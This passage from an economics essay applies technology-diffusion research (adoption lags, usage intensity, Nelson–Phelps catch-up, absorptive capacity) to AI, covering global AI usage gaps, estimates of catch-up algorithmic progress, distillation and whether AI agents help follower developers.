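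Where the American records skip the exact level, they interpolate. If American use was *X*₁ in year *s*₁ and *X*₂ in the next recorded year *s*₂, and the other country's use *X* is somewhere between, the matching year is

τ = *s*₁ + (*s*₂ − *s*₁)(*X* − *X*₁)/(*X*₂ − *X*₁),

and the usage lag in year *t* is *t* − τ. The method needs a long series only for the United States, since a single observation is enough for every other country.

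Epoch AI's four-month figure for open models is also a calendar lag, so usage lags are the figures in the growth literature closest to it in definition. However, usage lags measure how much people use a technology, while Epoch measures what a model can do.

Usage lags are generally long for older technologies. Comin and colleagues found that countries more than 50 years behind in electricity in 1970 produced too little per person to keep a 60-watt bulb lit continuously. A usage lag can be long because a technology arrived late or because people use little of it, and the measure does not distinguish between these causes.

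Measuring lags against the United States also assumes that it is the frontier. Comin and colleagues noted in the first version of the paper that 28 of 145 countries used mobile phones more intensively than the United States did in 2000. For such a technology, a country's lag behind the United States is smaller than its lag behind the actual leader. An AI lag measured against one named company would have the same problem once another company overtook that company.

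The same method works for income. In 2000, China's GDP per person matched the American level of 1894, a lag of 106 years. South Korea's lag fell from 183 years in 1950 to 34 in 2000, while Argentina's rose from 16 to 59. On average, the countries furthest behind in 1950 reduced their lags most, even though studies of growth rates have generally not found that poor countries grow faster than rich ones.

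Comin and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by noting that changes in a country's lag depend on how its growth compares with past American growth from the same income level. Suppose a country grows 1.8 percent a year at an income level where the United States grew 1.5 percent, and the United States now grows 2 percent. Each year the country covers 1.2 years of American history, so its lag shrinks. But the ratio of American income to the country's income still rises, because the United States is growing faster today.

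### Convergence within a technology

Adoption and usage lags measure how far behind countries are, while *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* estimates how fast they catch up. The paper introduced a much larger data set, the Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT), which covers about 115 technologies and more than 150 countries, but the typical country has data for only 28 technologies. Of the technologies in CHAT, 49 are medical, and most of those are recorded only for OECD countries.

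For each technology, Comin and colleagues tested whether use per person grew faster in countries where it had been lower. It did for about nine in ten technologies. The average speed of catch-up was close to 4 percent a year, but the median was only 2.6 percent, a rate at which half the gap closes in 27 years. Errors in the early data could explain some of this catch-up, since a country whose first figure was too low would seem to catch up later. But the spread between countries also narrowed for 80 percent of technologies.

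These rates describe how fast gaps in logarithms shrink, so even a low rate can mean a large change in the ratio. In 1960, the United States had 400 times as many cars per person as India, and in 2000 it had about 50 times as many. The logarithmic gap shrank by only about 1 percent a year. At 4 percent a year, the ratio would have fallen to just over three by 2000.

A country can converge with the leaders in every technology and still not catch up overall. The same countries tend to lead or trail in each technology. The median correlation between countries' ranking in a single technology and their average ranking was 0.78, though only 0.54 within the OECD. If a follower starts late with every new technology, it can gain ground on each and still remain equally far behind overall, unless convergence speeds up. An AI developer would be in the same position if it matched each rival model after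 some months and then started late on the next.

Comin and colleagues found that convergence had sped up. The average speed was 2.4 percent a year for technologies developed before 1925 and 6.7 percent for later ones, which shortens the half-life from 29 years to about 10. Because many of the recent technologies are medical and have data only for rich countries, they checked those separately. The speed rose both for these and for technologies with worldwide data.

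Adoption lags fell steadily, but the increase in convergence looks more like a jump. Average convergence was 0.2 percent a year for technologies invented between 1901 and 1925, 5.5 percent for those from 1926 to 1950, and 8.7 percent for those from 1951 to 1975. It then fell to 3.8 percent for inventions from 1976 to 2000. That last estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 1.7 to 6 percent, and many recent technologies had little more than a decade of data. Still, the threefold increase comes from comparing two broad groups of inventions, and the newest inventions give no reason to extrapolate it.

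## Usage intensity after a technology arrives

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it. Comin and Hobijn's curves included a constant for each country that absorbed such differences in use, and they drew their conclusions from the arrival dates alone. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) used that constant to estimate usage intensity for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that poor countries get recent inventions almost as soon as rich countries do, but that the gap in usage intensity between the two groups is wider for recent inventions than for those of the early nineteenth century.

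### Late arrival and light use

Comin and Mestieri's equation has one term for each way a country's curve can shift, to the right for late arrival and down for light use. Without its terms for income and general trends, it is

ln(use/GDP) = β₃[ln *I* + 0.3 ln(*t* − *T*)],

where *I* is usage intensity, *T* is the year of arrival and *t* is the current year. The terms in square brackets measure how productive the country is with the technology, and β₃ converts this productivity into use.

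The effect of a late arrival fades. Suppose that one country adopted a technology in 1900 and an otherwise identical country adopted it in 1950. By the equation, the latecomer has 58 percent of the early adopter's productivity in 1960, 81 percent in 2000 and 89 percent in 2050. A country that also adopted in 1900 but has half the intensity stays at 50 percent throughout. (The latecomer's best vintage also remains older than the early adopter's, and Comin and Mestieri correct for this before they calculate intensity.)

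They fitted the curves much as Comin and Hobijn had, but they estimated each technology's trend and curvature mostly from American, British and French records rather than American records alone. Intensity is the height of a country's curve after adjusting for income, trends and when the technology arrived. They measure it relative to the average of seventeen rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan.

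Intensity is therefore a residual, and many things could lower it. A tax or a powerful interest group may discourage a technology's use. Cars are less useful without roads, and firms without credit may be unable to buy machines. Comin and Mestieri do not try to determine which cause matters most.

Their estimates also measure intensity in units of productivity, so an intensity of 50 percent does not mean half as many telephones. With the parameters they chose, a country whose intensity is 1 percent higher than that of an otherwise identical country produces about 4.6 percent more with the technology, and one with half the intensity produces only about 4 percent as much.

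### Lags converged while intensity diverged

The table gives average adoption lags in years. The last column expresses average intensity as a percentage of the Western level.

| Technology | Invention | Adoption lag | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
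| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 | 47 |

The overall average of 47 percent includes the Western countries, which stand at 100 by definition. Without them it falls to about 36 percent, although Comin and Mestieri describe the 47 percent in their introduction as the level of non-Western countries.

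Comin and Mestieri fitted trends by date of invention to see how the gaps in adoption lag and usage intensity between Western and other countries changed. For a technology invented in 1820, the trends imply a lag of 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the implied lags are 11 and 14 years, so the difference shrank from 42 years to about three. Over the same range of invention dates, usage intensity in non-Western countries fell from 55 percent of the Western level to 24 percent.

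The decline in intensity is much less regular than the fall in lags. Outside the West, the year of invention explains 41 percent of the variation in lags but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity. As the table shows, cars and telephones have larger intensity gaps than computers, which came much later. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline in intensity fitted the data better than a single drop around 1860 followed by a constant low level.

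The divergence could be an artefact of the method, because the correction for a country's older vintages depends on its lag. The correction shrinks as lags converge, which alone could make intensity seem to fall. Without any correction, however, intensity outside the West still falls by 0.37 percent with each later year of invention, compared with 0.50 percent in the main estimate.

Another worry is that poor countries may use less of a technology simply because they are poor. The main equation assumes that use rises in proportion to GDP, but historical data from the United States, Britain and France suggest that it rises faster than GDP. When Comin and Mestieri allowed for this, they still found a decline of 0.44 percent a year. The result seems fairly robust if the history of these three rich countries is a good guide to how demand grows elsewhere.

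### What the two gaps did to incomes

Comin and Mestieri simulated how these trends would have affected incomes. In the simulation, income at the frontier grows 0.2 percent a year until 1765 and 2 percent a year in the long run after that. Countries follow with their estimated lags and intensities. The ratio of Western to non-Western income starts at about 2.5 and grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. In economist Angus Maddison's historical statistics, it grew by a factor of 3.9.

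They also ran the simulation with lags, intensity or both frozen at their early levels. These are the factors by which the income ratio grew by 2000:

| | Intensity frozen | Intensity diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Lags frozen | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Lags converge | About 1 | 2.95 |

Even when neither gap changes, the income ratio doubles, because the same lag produces a larger income difference when the leaders' income grows faster. A 42-year lead makes the leaders only 9 percent richer if their income grows 0.2 percent a year, but 2.3 times as rich if it grows 2 percent.

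By 1900, the income ratio had grown by 32 percent in the full simulation and by 16 percent with usage intensity held fixed. Adoption lags therefore account for about half of the nineteenth-century divergence, and intensity for the rest. In the twentieth century, lags fell faster in poor countries, which alone would have brought relative incomes back to roughly their 1820 level, but the widening intensity gap outweighed this.

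Comin and Mestieri's model reproduces about three-quarters of the divergence in incomes. This counts in its favour because they did not use income gaps to choose their trends in lags and intensity. The model matches growth rates less well. Simulated Western income grows 0.80 percent a year between 1820 and 1913, against 1.21 percent in Maddison's data. They also treat 25 technologies as representative of all technology.

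### Mobile networks and internet use

Fink and colleagues found that the newest digital technologies have among the smallest intensity gaps, which suggests that the gaps have not kept widening. They added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) to Comin and Mestieri's list. They estimated average intensity in developing economies at 53 percent of the advanced level, but this average again seems to include the advanced economies. They also estimated a figure of 44 percent for developing economies alone.

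Usage intensity in developing economies was 110 percent of the level in advanced economies for 2G mobile networks, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. Fink and colleagues call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging, in which a country skips an older technology and goes straight to a newer one, in this case from no fixed telephone lines to mobile networks.

However, their network data include everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so coverage is closer to arrival than to use. Where the data measure ownership or use, average intensity was 50 percent for personal computers, 43 percent for mobile phones and 44 percent for the internet, slightly lower than Comin and Mestieri's figures for the same technologies.

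The evidence for convergence is also thin. Fink and colleagues estimate that, among technologies invented after 1990, intensity in developing economies rises by 1.2 percent with each later year of invention. But the only such technologies in their sample are 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and for 2G they discarded the estimates for 87 of 110 countries as implausible or imprecise. Their abstract gives a 15-year lag for technologies invented since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with their results, since the only two in the sample, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years.

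The coverage figures show that a network can reach most people in a poor country within a few years of its invention. This matters for AI because anyone with network coverage and a suitable device can, in principle, use a chatbot that runs in a data centre on another continent.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, reached many countries almost at once. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70 percent of worldwide traffic at launch, but only about 25 percent a month later. These shares do not show whether every country had users by then, but they suggest that the adoption lag was a matter of weeks for much of the world.

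The broadest comparison of use since then is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts that share at 17.8 percent worldwide for the first quarter of 2026. The Straits Times, in *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), reports 27.5 percent for developed countries and 15.4 percent for developing ones.

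The gap between developed and developing countries' shares of AI users grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 in the second half, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, and then to 12.1 in early 2026. But the ratio of the two shares hardly moved, from 1.75 in both halves of 2025 to 1.79 in early 2026. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity gaps as ratios, so by their standard the gap stayed roughly constant.

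Microsoft's estimates start from activity on its own products, mainly Windows computers. They capture Apple devices only partially and lack consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which sets out the method for 147 economies, scales up the raw data to account for mobile use and people's access to devices. The estimates must depend heavily on this adjustment where most people go online by phone.

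Microsoft's measure also does not distinguish a daily user from someone who tried a chatbot once. *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026), a Polish news article from Forsal.pl, reports that a single visit to any of 19 tools is enough to count. Microsoft therefore measures how many people use AI, but usage intensity also depends on how much each person uses it.

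Usage looks far more unequal when measured by visits. The World Bank's cross-country data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in May 2025, ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones, 8 times as many as in lower-middle-income countries, and 3 times as many as in upper-middle-income countries. Because these figures are per internet user, the lack of internet access in poor countries cannot explain them.

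Some of the difference could come from counting only ChatGPT use. The World Bank's count leaves out users of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot that The Decoder says has become more popular in Africa. Website traffic may also miss people who use ChatGPT through a phone app. These omissions seem unlikely to explain most of a fiftyfold gap, although they could explain much of a threefold one. The fiftyfold ratio is also not directly comparable with Microsoft's, since low-income countries are only the poorest part of the developing world.

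Data on what people do with AI would come even closer to measuring usage intensity. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates how much labour cost AI saves and in which occupations. It uses five waves of the Anthropic Economic Index, from January 2025 to February 2026, which track how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The index gives more detail about each user's work than Microsoft's count, but it excludes people who use only other companies' models.

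AI use also varies within countries. Gibson (2026), in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, reports OECD findings that large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm. Firms in the same country can generally buy the same AI products at the same time, so differences in when the technology arrived can hardly explain this gap.

The countries that build the best models are not the heaviest users, so the share of a country's people who use AI indicates little about how far its developers are from the frontier. In early 2026, the United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking by share of AI users with 70.1 percent, and the United States came 21st with 31.3 percent. The estimate for China was 16.4 percent, though Forsal.pl notes that official Chinese figures had been much higher.

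### Early gaps and lasting ones

In Comin and Mestieri's model, if two countries receive a technology at the same time, any difference in use that income does not explain is a permanent difference in intensity. The permanence is an assumption, because the model gives each country a single intensity for each technology and cannot represent a country that slowly learns to use the technology more. Comin and Mestieri argue that the assumption is a reasonable approximation because their curves fit the data fairly well. They had more than a century of data for some technologies, whereas ChatGPT has existed for less than four years.

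So short a record may be unable to separate a lasting gap from a temporary one. Economists have traditionally described the share of people who use a technology with an S-shaped curve,

*Y*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *bt*))),

where *K* is the share that the country eventually reaches, *b* is the speed of adoption and *a* sets the timing. While the share is still far below *K*, the formula is close to *Ke*^(*a* + *bt*), and halving *K* has the same effect as a delay of ln 2/*b* years. If *b* is 0.5 a year, a country that will only ever reach half the leader's share looks the same as one that is about 17 months behind. With about 15 percent of working-age people in developing countries using AI, many of these countries are probably still early enough on the curve for the two cases to look alike.

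Even if the share of users eventually became equal everywhere, use per person might still differ. Fink and colleagues note that S-shaped curves describe diffusion poorly when they account for how much each adopter uses a technology. Mobile network coverage in developing economies caught up, but the use of phones and the internet remained well behind.

Older technologies give some reason to expect lasting gaps. The telephone and electricity were more than a century old by the end of the twentieth century, yet their average intensities were only 34 and 48 percent of the Western level. Microsoft's explanations for the AI gap include poor access to electricity and the internet and a lack of basic digital skills, according to The Straits Times. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions. Countries rarely fix any of these problems within a few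 years.

Microsoft also blames models' weaker performance in languages other than English, but this barrier can fall quickly. The Decoder reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's college entrance test, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of South Koreans using AI grew by more than 80 percent after October 2024 and reached 30.7 percent in the second half of 2025, the largest gain of any country in that half-year. Government investment in AI education and a fashion for AI-generated cartoon images, which drew in millions of new users, also contributed. The ten countries with the largest gains were all high-income economies, so South Korea's rise is better evidence that a rich country can overcome a language barrier than that poor countries will soon catch up.

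## Absorptive capacity and the advantage of starting behind

A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, but it may lack the skill to copy it. Economists have built theories on both observations. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that latecomers have an advantage because they can adopt techniques that others have already paid to develop. The further behind a country is, the more techniques it can choose from, so it should be able to grow faster. Benhabib and Spiegel call this the catch-up hypothesis in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002).

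In 1989 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal wrote that doing research leads a firm to its own discoveries and also makes it better at understanding other people's. They called the ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". If they are right, a follower that gives up research to copy others may no longer understand what it is copying.

Even a skilled recipient needs time to adopt a technology. During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States the plans for its jet engine, and the Americans took ten months to redraw them to suit American usage. It took this long even though the British were trying to help and the Americans already had a large aircraft industry. *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000) takes this example from the economist Kenneth Arrow.

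### Closing a fixed share of the gap

The standard equation for technological catch-up comes from *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966). Nelson and Phelps began by observing that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier, presumably because they could tell which ones were promising. A farmer who learns little from technical journals is wise to wait until a neighbour has succeeded with a new method.

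Let *T* be productivity at the frontier and *A* the follower's productivity. Nelson and Phelps assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *c*(*T* − *A*),

so *c* is the diffusion rate, and it rises with education. If the frontier grows at a rate *g*, the follower's relative position *x* = *A*/*T* changes by

d*x*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *x*) − *gx*.

The first term is what the follower gains by copying, and the second is what it loses because the frontier moves. They cancel out when

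*x* = *c*/(*c* + *g*).

If the frontier grows 2 percent a year, a follower that closes 4 percent of the gap each year ends up with two-thirds of the leader's productivity, wherever it starts. One that closes 2 percent ends up with half. At the 4 percent rate, a country at 10 percent of the frontier rises towards two-thirds and a country at 90 percent falls towards it, each covering half the distance to that level in about twelve years. Both eventually grow 2 percent a year. More education would bring them closer to the leader without changing their long-run growth rate.

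Eaton and Kortum's ratio for a follower that gets all its ideas from one leader, ε/(ε + θ*g*), has the same form as Nelson and Phelps's. Each missing idea has a constant chance of arriving in a given year, so the follower again closes a fixed share of the gap, though here the gap is in ideas rather than productivity. Nelson and Phelps explain the gap by the education of managers and Eaton and Kortum by random delays, but both models lead to a constant ratio, so a stable productivity gap is not evidence for one over the other.

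Nelson and Phelps first tried a simpler model, in which the follower is always a fixed number of years behind. They found it unsatisfactory, partly because firms have more reason to adopt techniques quickly when those techniques are more profitable. An AI forecast in which rivals stay six months behind, whatever happens at the frontier, makes the assumption they rejected.

### Falling behind for good

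In the Nelson–Phelps model, no follower keeps falling further behind the frontier forever, because its growth from copying, *c*(*T*/*A* − 1), rises without limit as the gap widens. With *c* at 4 percent, a country at one-hundredth of the frontier would grow by nearly 400 percent a year, which is absurd.

Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with a version in which copying can never add more than *c* to the growth rate. They also let followers do research, as Gan's takeoff model does. If the leader's own research makes its productivity grow at *g*ₘ and the follower's own research contributes *g*ᵢ, the follower's growth rate is

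*g*ᵢ + *c*(*A*ₘ/*A*ᵢ − 1) in the Nelson–Phelps version, and

*g*ᵢ + *c*(1 − *A*ᵢ/*A*ₘ) in the logistic version.

The logistic version accounts for the difficulty of adopting technology very different from what a country already uses. For example, a machine designed for a country with plenty of capital and few workers may be of little use in one with little capital and many workers.

A follower's steady-state productivity relative to the leader's is *c*/(*c* + *g*ₘ − *g*ᵢ) in the Nelson–Phelps version and 1 − (*g*ₘ − *g*ᵢ)/*c* in the logistic version. The logistic ratio is positive only if *c* is greater than *g*ₘ − *g*ᵢ. If *c* is smaller, even the fastest possible copying cannot make up for the leader's faster research, and the follower's relative productivity falls towards zero.

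In the table, the leader's research adds 2 percent a year and the follower's adds 0.5 percent, so the threshold is 1.5 percent.

| Diffusion rate *c* | Follower's final position, Nelson–Phelps | Follower's final position, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 67% of the leader | 50% of the leader |
| 1% a year | 40% of the leader | Falls towards zero |

A country with a diffusion rate of 1 percent that starts at half the leader's productivity falls to 41 percent after a century in the Nelson–Phelps version and to 22 percent in the logistic one. After twenty years the figures are 46 and 41 percent, so it would take a long record to tell which version is right.

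Using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, Benhabib and Spiegel estimated an equation that includes both versions as special cases. The results favoured the logistic version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to grow faster than the United States in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is limited support for the threshold, because it was estimated from the same data, and Benhabib and Spiegel do not claim the comparison is a formal test. By 1995 the estimated threshold was 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below it.

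Independent evidence supports some kind of threshold. *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth* (Xu, 2000) examines technology transfer by American multinationals to 40 countries. The transfer raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones, and countries needed a minimum level of human capital to benefit.

A follower above the threshold can still level off well below the leader. In *A Herding-Based Model of Technological Transfer and Economic Convergence*, Gontis and Kolinets (2026) fitted a logistic equation that omits the follower's own research to eleven Central and Eastern European countries, with Germany as the frontier. German productivity grew 3.8 percent a year in current prices, which includes inflation. The fitted diffusion rates ranged from 8.6 percent a year in Croatia to 14.9 percent in Romania. All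 are far above the threshold, but by the steady-state formula Croatia would level off at 56 percent of German productivity and Romania at 74 percent. The rates depend on the choice of leader, and Romania's falls to 12.6 percent if the United States is the frontier.

### Research as a way of learning

Years of schooling are a crude measure of absorptive capacity. Griffith and colleagues tested Cohen and Levinthal's idea more directly, using data on research spending in thirteen manufacturing industries and twelve OECD countries. For each industry and year, they took the country with the highest productivity as the frontier. They estimated how an industry's growth depended on its research, on its gap to the frontier, and on the product of the two.

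Leaving out the terms for particular years, countries and industries, their preferred estimate is

growth = 0.12*F* + 0.42*R* + (0.068 + 1.02*R*) × gap.

Here *F* is growth at the frontier, *R* is research spending as a share of the industry's output, and the gap is measured in logarithms. 0.42*R* is the effect of research on innovation, and 1.02*R* is its effect on the diffusion rate. An industry that does no research closes 6.8 percent of its gap each year, while one that spends 5 percent of its output on research closes about 12 percent.

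Research is therefore worth more to a follower than to a leader. If an industry at the frontier spends an extra 1 percent of its output on research, its annual growth rises by 0.42 percentage points. In an industry with half the leader's productivity, the same increase adds 1.1 points, nearly two-thirds of which come from learning.

The diffusion rate of 6.8 percent without any research is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that only researchers can absorb research, because these were all rich countries with educated workers. When Griffith and colleagues let the diffusion rate depend on higher education as well, the part that required neither research nor education fell to 2.3 percent a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Trade with the frontier country had only a small effect.

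Industries may also spend more on research when they already expect to grow, in which case the estimated effect of research would be too high. Griffith and colleagues reduce this problem by using the previous year's research and comparing each industry with its own average over time, but they cannot rule it out. Errors in measured productivity are less of a worry. An industry whose productivity is understated one year will seem to catch up the next, but the estimated catch-up hardly changed when Griffith and colleagues used an earlier year's gap to correct for this.

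Applying these numbers to AI laboratories is a stretch. The highest average research share in the sample was 25 percent of output, in American transport equipment, and research makes up much more of an AI laboratory's work. The finding that a follower's own research and its copying reinforce each other is more likely to carry over. If it does, an estimate of how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion does not show how it would do without its own research.

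### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

One way to measure the latecomer's advantage in AI is by how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing capability falls. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's leading model in a year, provided the developer had the best methods by then. Researchers call this decline catch-up algorithmic progress, although it also includes gains from better data.

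Estimates vary widely for how fast the computing needed to reach a given capability falls. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 3 each year between 2012 and 2023, counting only the first and largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar capability directly and finds yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400. The median is about 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

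The highest well-known estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The post uses the scores of models released between 2023 and 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, it selects the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to estimate how fast the compute required fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold reduction per year. An average using weights chosen by the author's judgement is about 60-fold.

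The last column below shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would wait at each rate if it always got the best methods immediately.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
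| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

The figure of 60 depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45, where the fitted line implies that the requirement fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. Without that threshold, the same weights give a factor of about 25 a year.

A commenter on the post objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the results. Their developers had supposedly used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models would look like rapid progress by comparison. The author reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted average fell from 60 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but replied that this was a large fall for removing two models.

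The critic also raised objections that a rerun could not answer. Developers may increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data. Newer models also use more computing on each answer, so some of the computing saved in training is just moved to when the model is used. All of these would make the estimates too high. The critic still agreed that 3 times a year was too low.

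The author's and the critic's final forecasts were similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, using an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute. The author predicted that, a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would need a twentieth of this amount, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Their 80 percent intervals overlapped widely. Checking the forecasts requires scores on the version of the index they used.

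Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's own views, criticises the method more generally because each line rests on only a handful of models. For instance, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell that fast every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. The essay's best guess is that it falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's overall guess is 20, with an interval from 2 to 200. A figure around 10 seems reasonable, but both intervals include 3.

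Even a precise figure could not serve as the diffusion rate *c* in the Nelson–Phelps equation, because the requirement falls when anyone, including the original leader, trains an equally good model with less computing. In one of MIRI's own checks, Alibaba improved on its own work when a new Qwen model did better than one from seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training computing. The estimates show how much computing a follower could save by using the best available methods, but *c* also depends on how soon the follower learns of those methods and whether it can make them work.

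*The Closing Window* (2026) cites a published range of 3 to 60 times a year for the rate of progress and argues that, if progress continues, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. How soon that happens depends on how much a small developer needs besides computing power.

### What an AI developer needs in order to copy

Computing is part of absorptive capacity, because developers with more of it gain more from some methods. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments that compared the transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations implies a saving of more than 20,000-fold, though the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸.

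If the savings from better algorithms do grow with scale, a follower with a small cluster gains less from reading the same paper than the leader does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, where better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough computing to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also estimates that the computing used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. Access to chips thus limits which ideas a follower can use, as well as how many models it can train.

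Developers also need computing power to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A latecomer can skip the leader's failed experiments if it learns which methods the leader kept.

The value of experienced staff and engineering infrastructure is harder to measure. The best available evidence may come from comparing models released at about the same time. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3. According to MIRI, the two models scored in the same band, but Claude used roughly a tenth as much computing. Both companies had access to the same published research, so the difference probably reflects better staff, infrastructure, data or secret methods at Anthropic. The comparison cannot separate these factors, and it relies on outsiders' estimates of each company's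 computing use.

Such large differences would be surprising if computing and published research were all that mattered. Yet the statistical models behind some of the estimates above assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The Epoch AI essay calls this assumption clearly false, although an earlier paper by the same author relied on it. The essay also reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill that correcting the assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

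Data may matter more than algorithms. The same essay argues that most measured algorithmic progress may be better training data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks on which models can practise. A follower cannot get this data from a paper and would need money and experience to build its own.

A follower with weak data can partly make up for it through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the computing used to train the original, though the original had to be trained first. Distillation may therefore let a follower make up for weak data more easily than for a lack of chips, as long as it can obtain the leader's outputs. It is less useful for overtaking the leader, because it relies on a model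 that already has the capability.

Firms that only use AI need to be good at reorganising their work around a chatbot, which they can do without being able to train one. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that once everyone has access to the same model, differences in absorptive capacity must explain why some firms get better results. That claim is too strong, since firms also differ in how much of their work AI can do.

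### Whether AI agents can replace missing capacity

AI agents that write code and run experiments might supply some of what a follower lacks. They could most plausibly do the work of engineers, since reproducing a known method takes a lot of programming. If so, they would raise both the follower's innovation and the diffusion rate, as extra research spending did in the industries that Griffith and colleagues studied.

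There is little evidence on whether this has happened. The estimates of catch-up progress measure how much computing a model needed, but not how much of its training code an agent wrote. MIRI deliberately includes savings from using existing models to help build new ones, so its figure already covers any help from agents. But it does not separate this help from distillation or new algorithms, and its data end in September 2025. A better test would compare followers that had similar chips but different access to agents.

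Agents are less likely to make up for missing computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that if algorithms favour large scales, even much better algorithms would not bring arbitrarily large advances until developers had enough computing to use them. This would hold back a leader too, but a follower with fewer chips would reach the limit sooner. But the paper also suggests that an AI told to improve itself with fixed computing might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, and such methods would suit a follower well.

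A follower may also be unable to get the best agents. MIRI mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If a leader kept its agents to itself, followers would have to rely on open-weight models or their own agents, which would probably be worse.

Even equal access to agents might not help a follower keep its place, because the leader would have them too. In the earlier logistic example, the leader's research added 2 percent a year, the follower's added 0.5 percent, and a diffusion rate of 3 percent kept the follower at half the leader's level. If agents double the speed of both sides' research and also double the diffusion rate, the follower stays at half. If the diffusion rate remains at 3 percent, the follower is exactly at the threshold, and its relative level slowly falls towards zero. To hold its position, the follower would need agents to speed up learning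 from the leader as much as they speed up research.

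## Embodied and disembodied technology in AI chips and algorithms

Economists call a technology embodied if using it requires acquiring new equipment, and disembodied if it consists of knowledge that people can apply with equipment they already own. A follower in AI has to buy chips, which are embodied technology, but can learn a training method, which is disembodied, from a paper. Investment and trade determine how fast embodied technology spreads, while disembodied technology spreads as fast as people learn it. AI depends on both, and governments have found it easier to restrict chip exports than the spread of ideas.

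### Jets and cotton mills

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow proposed what became the standard way of measuring technical progress. Output is

*y* = *zF*(*k*, *l*),

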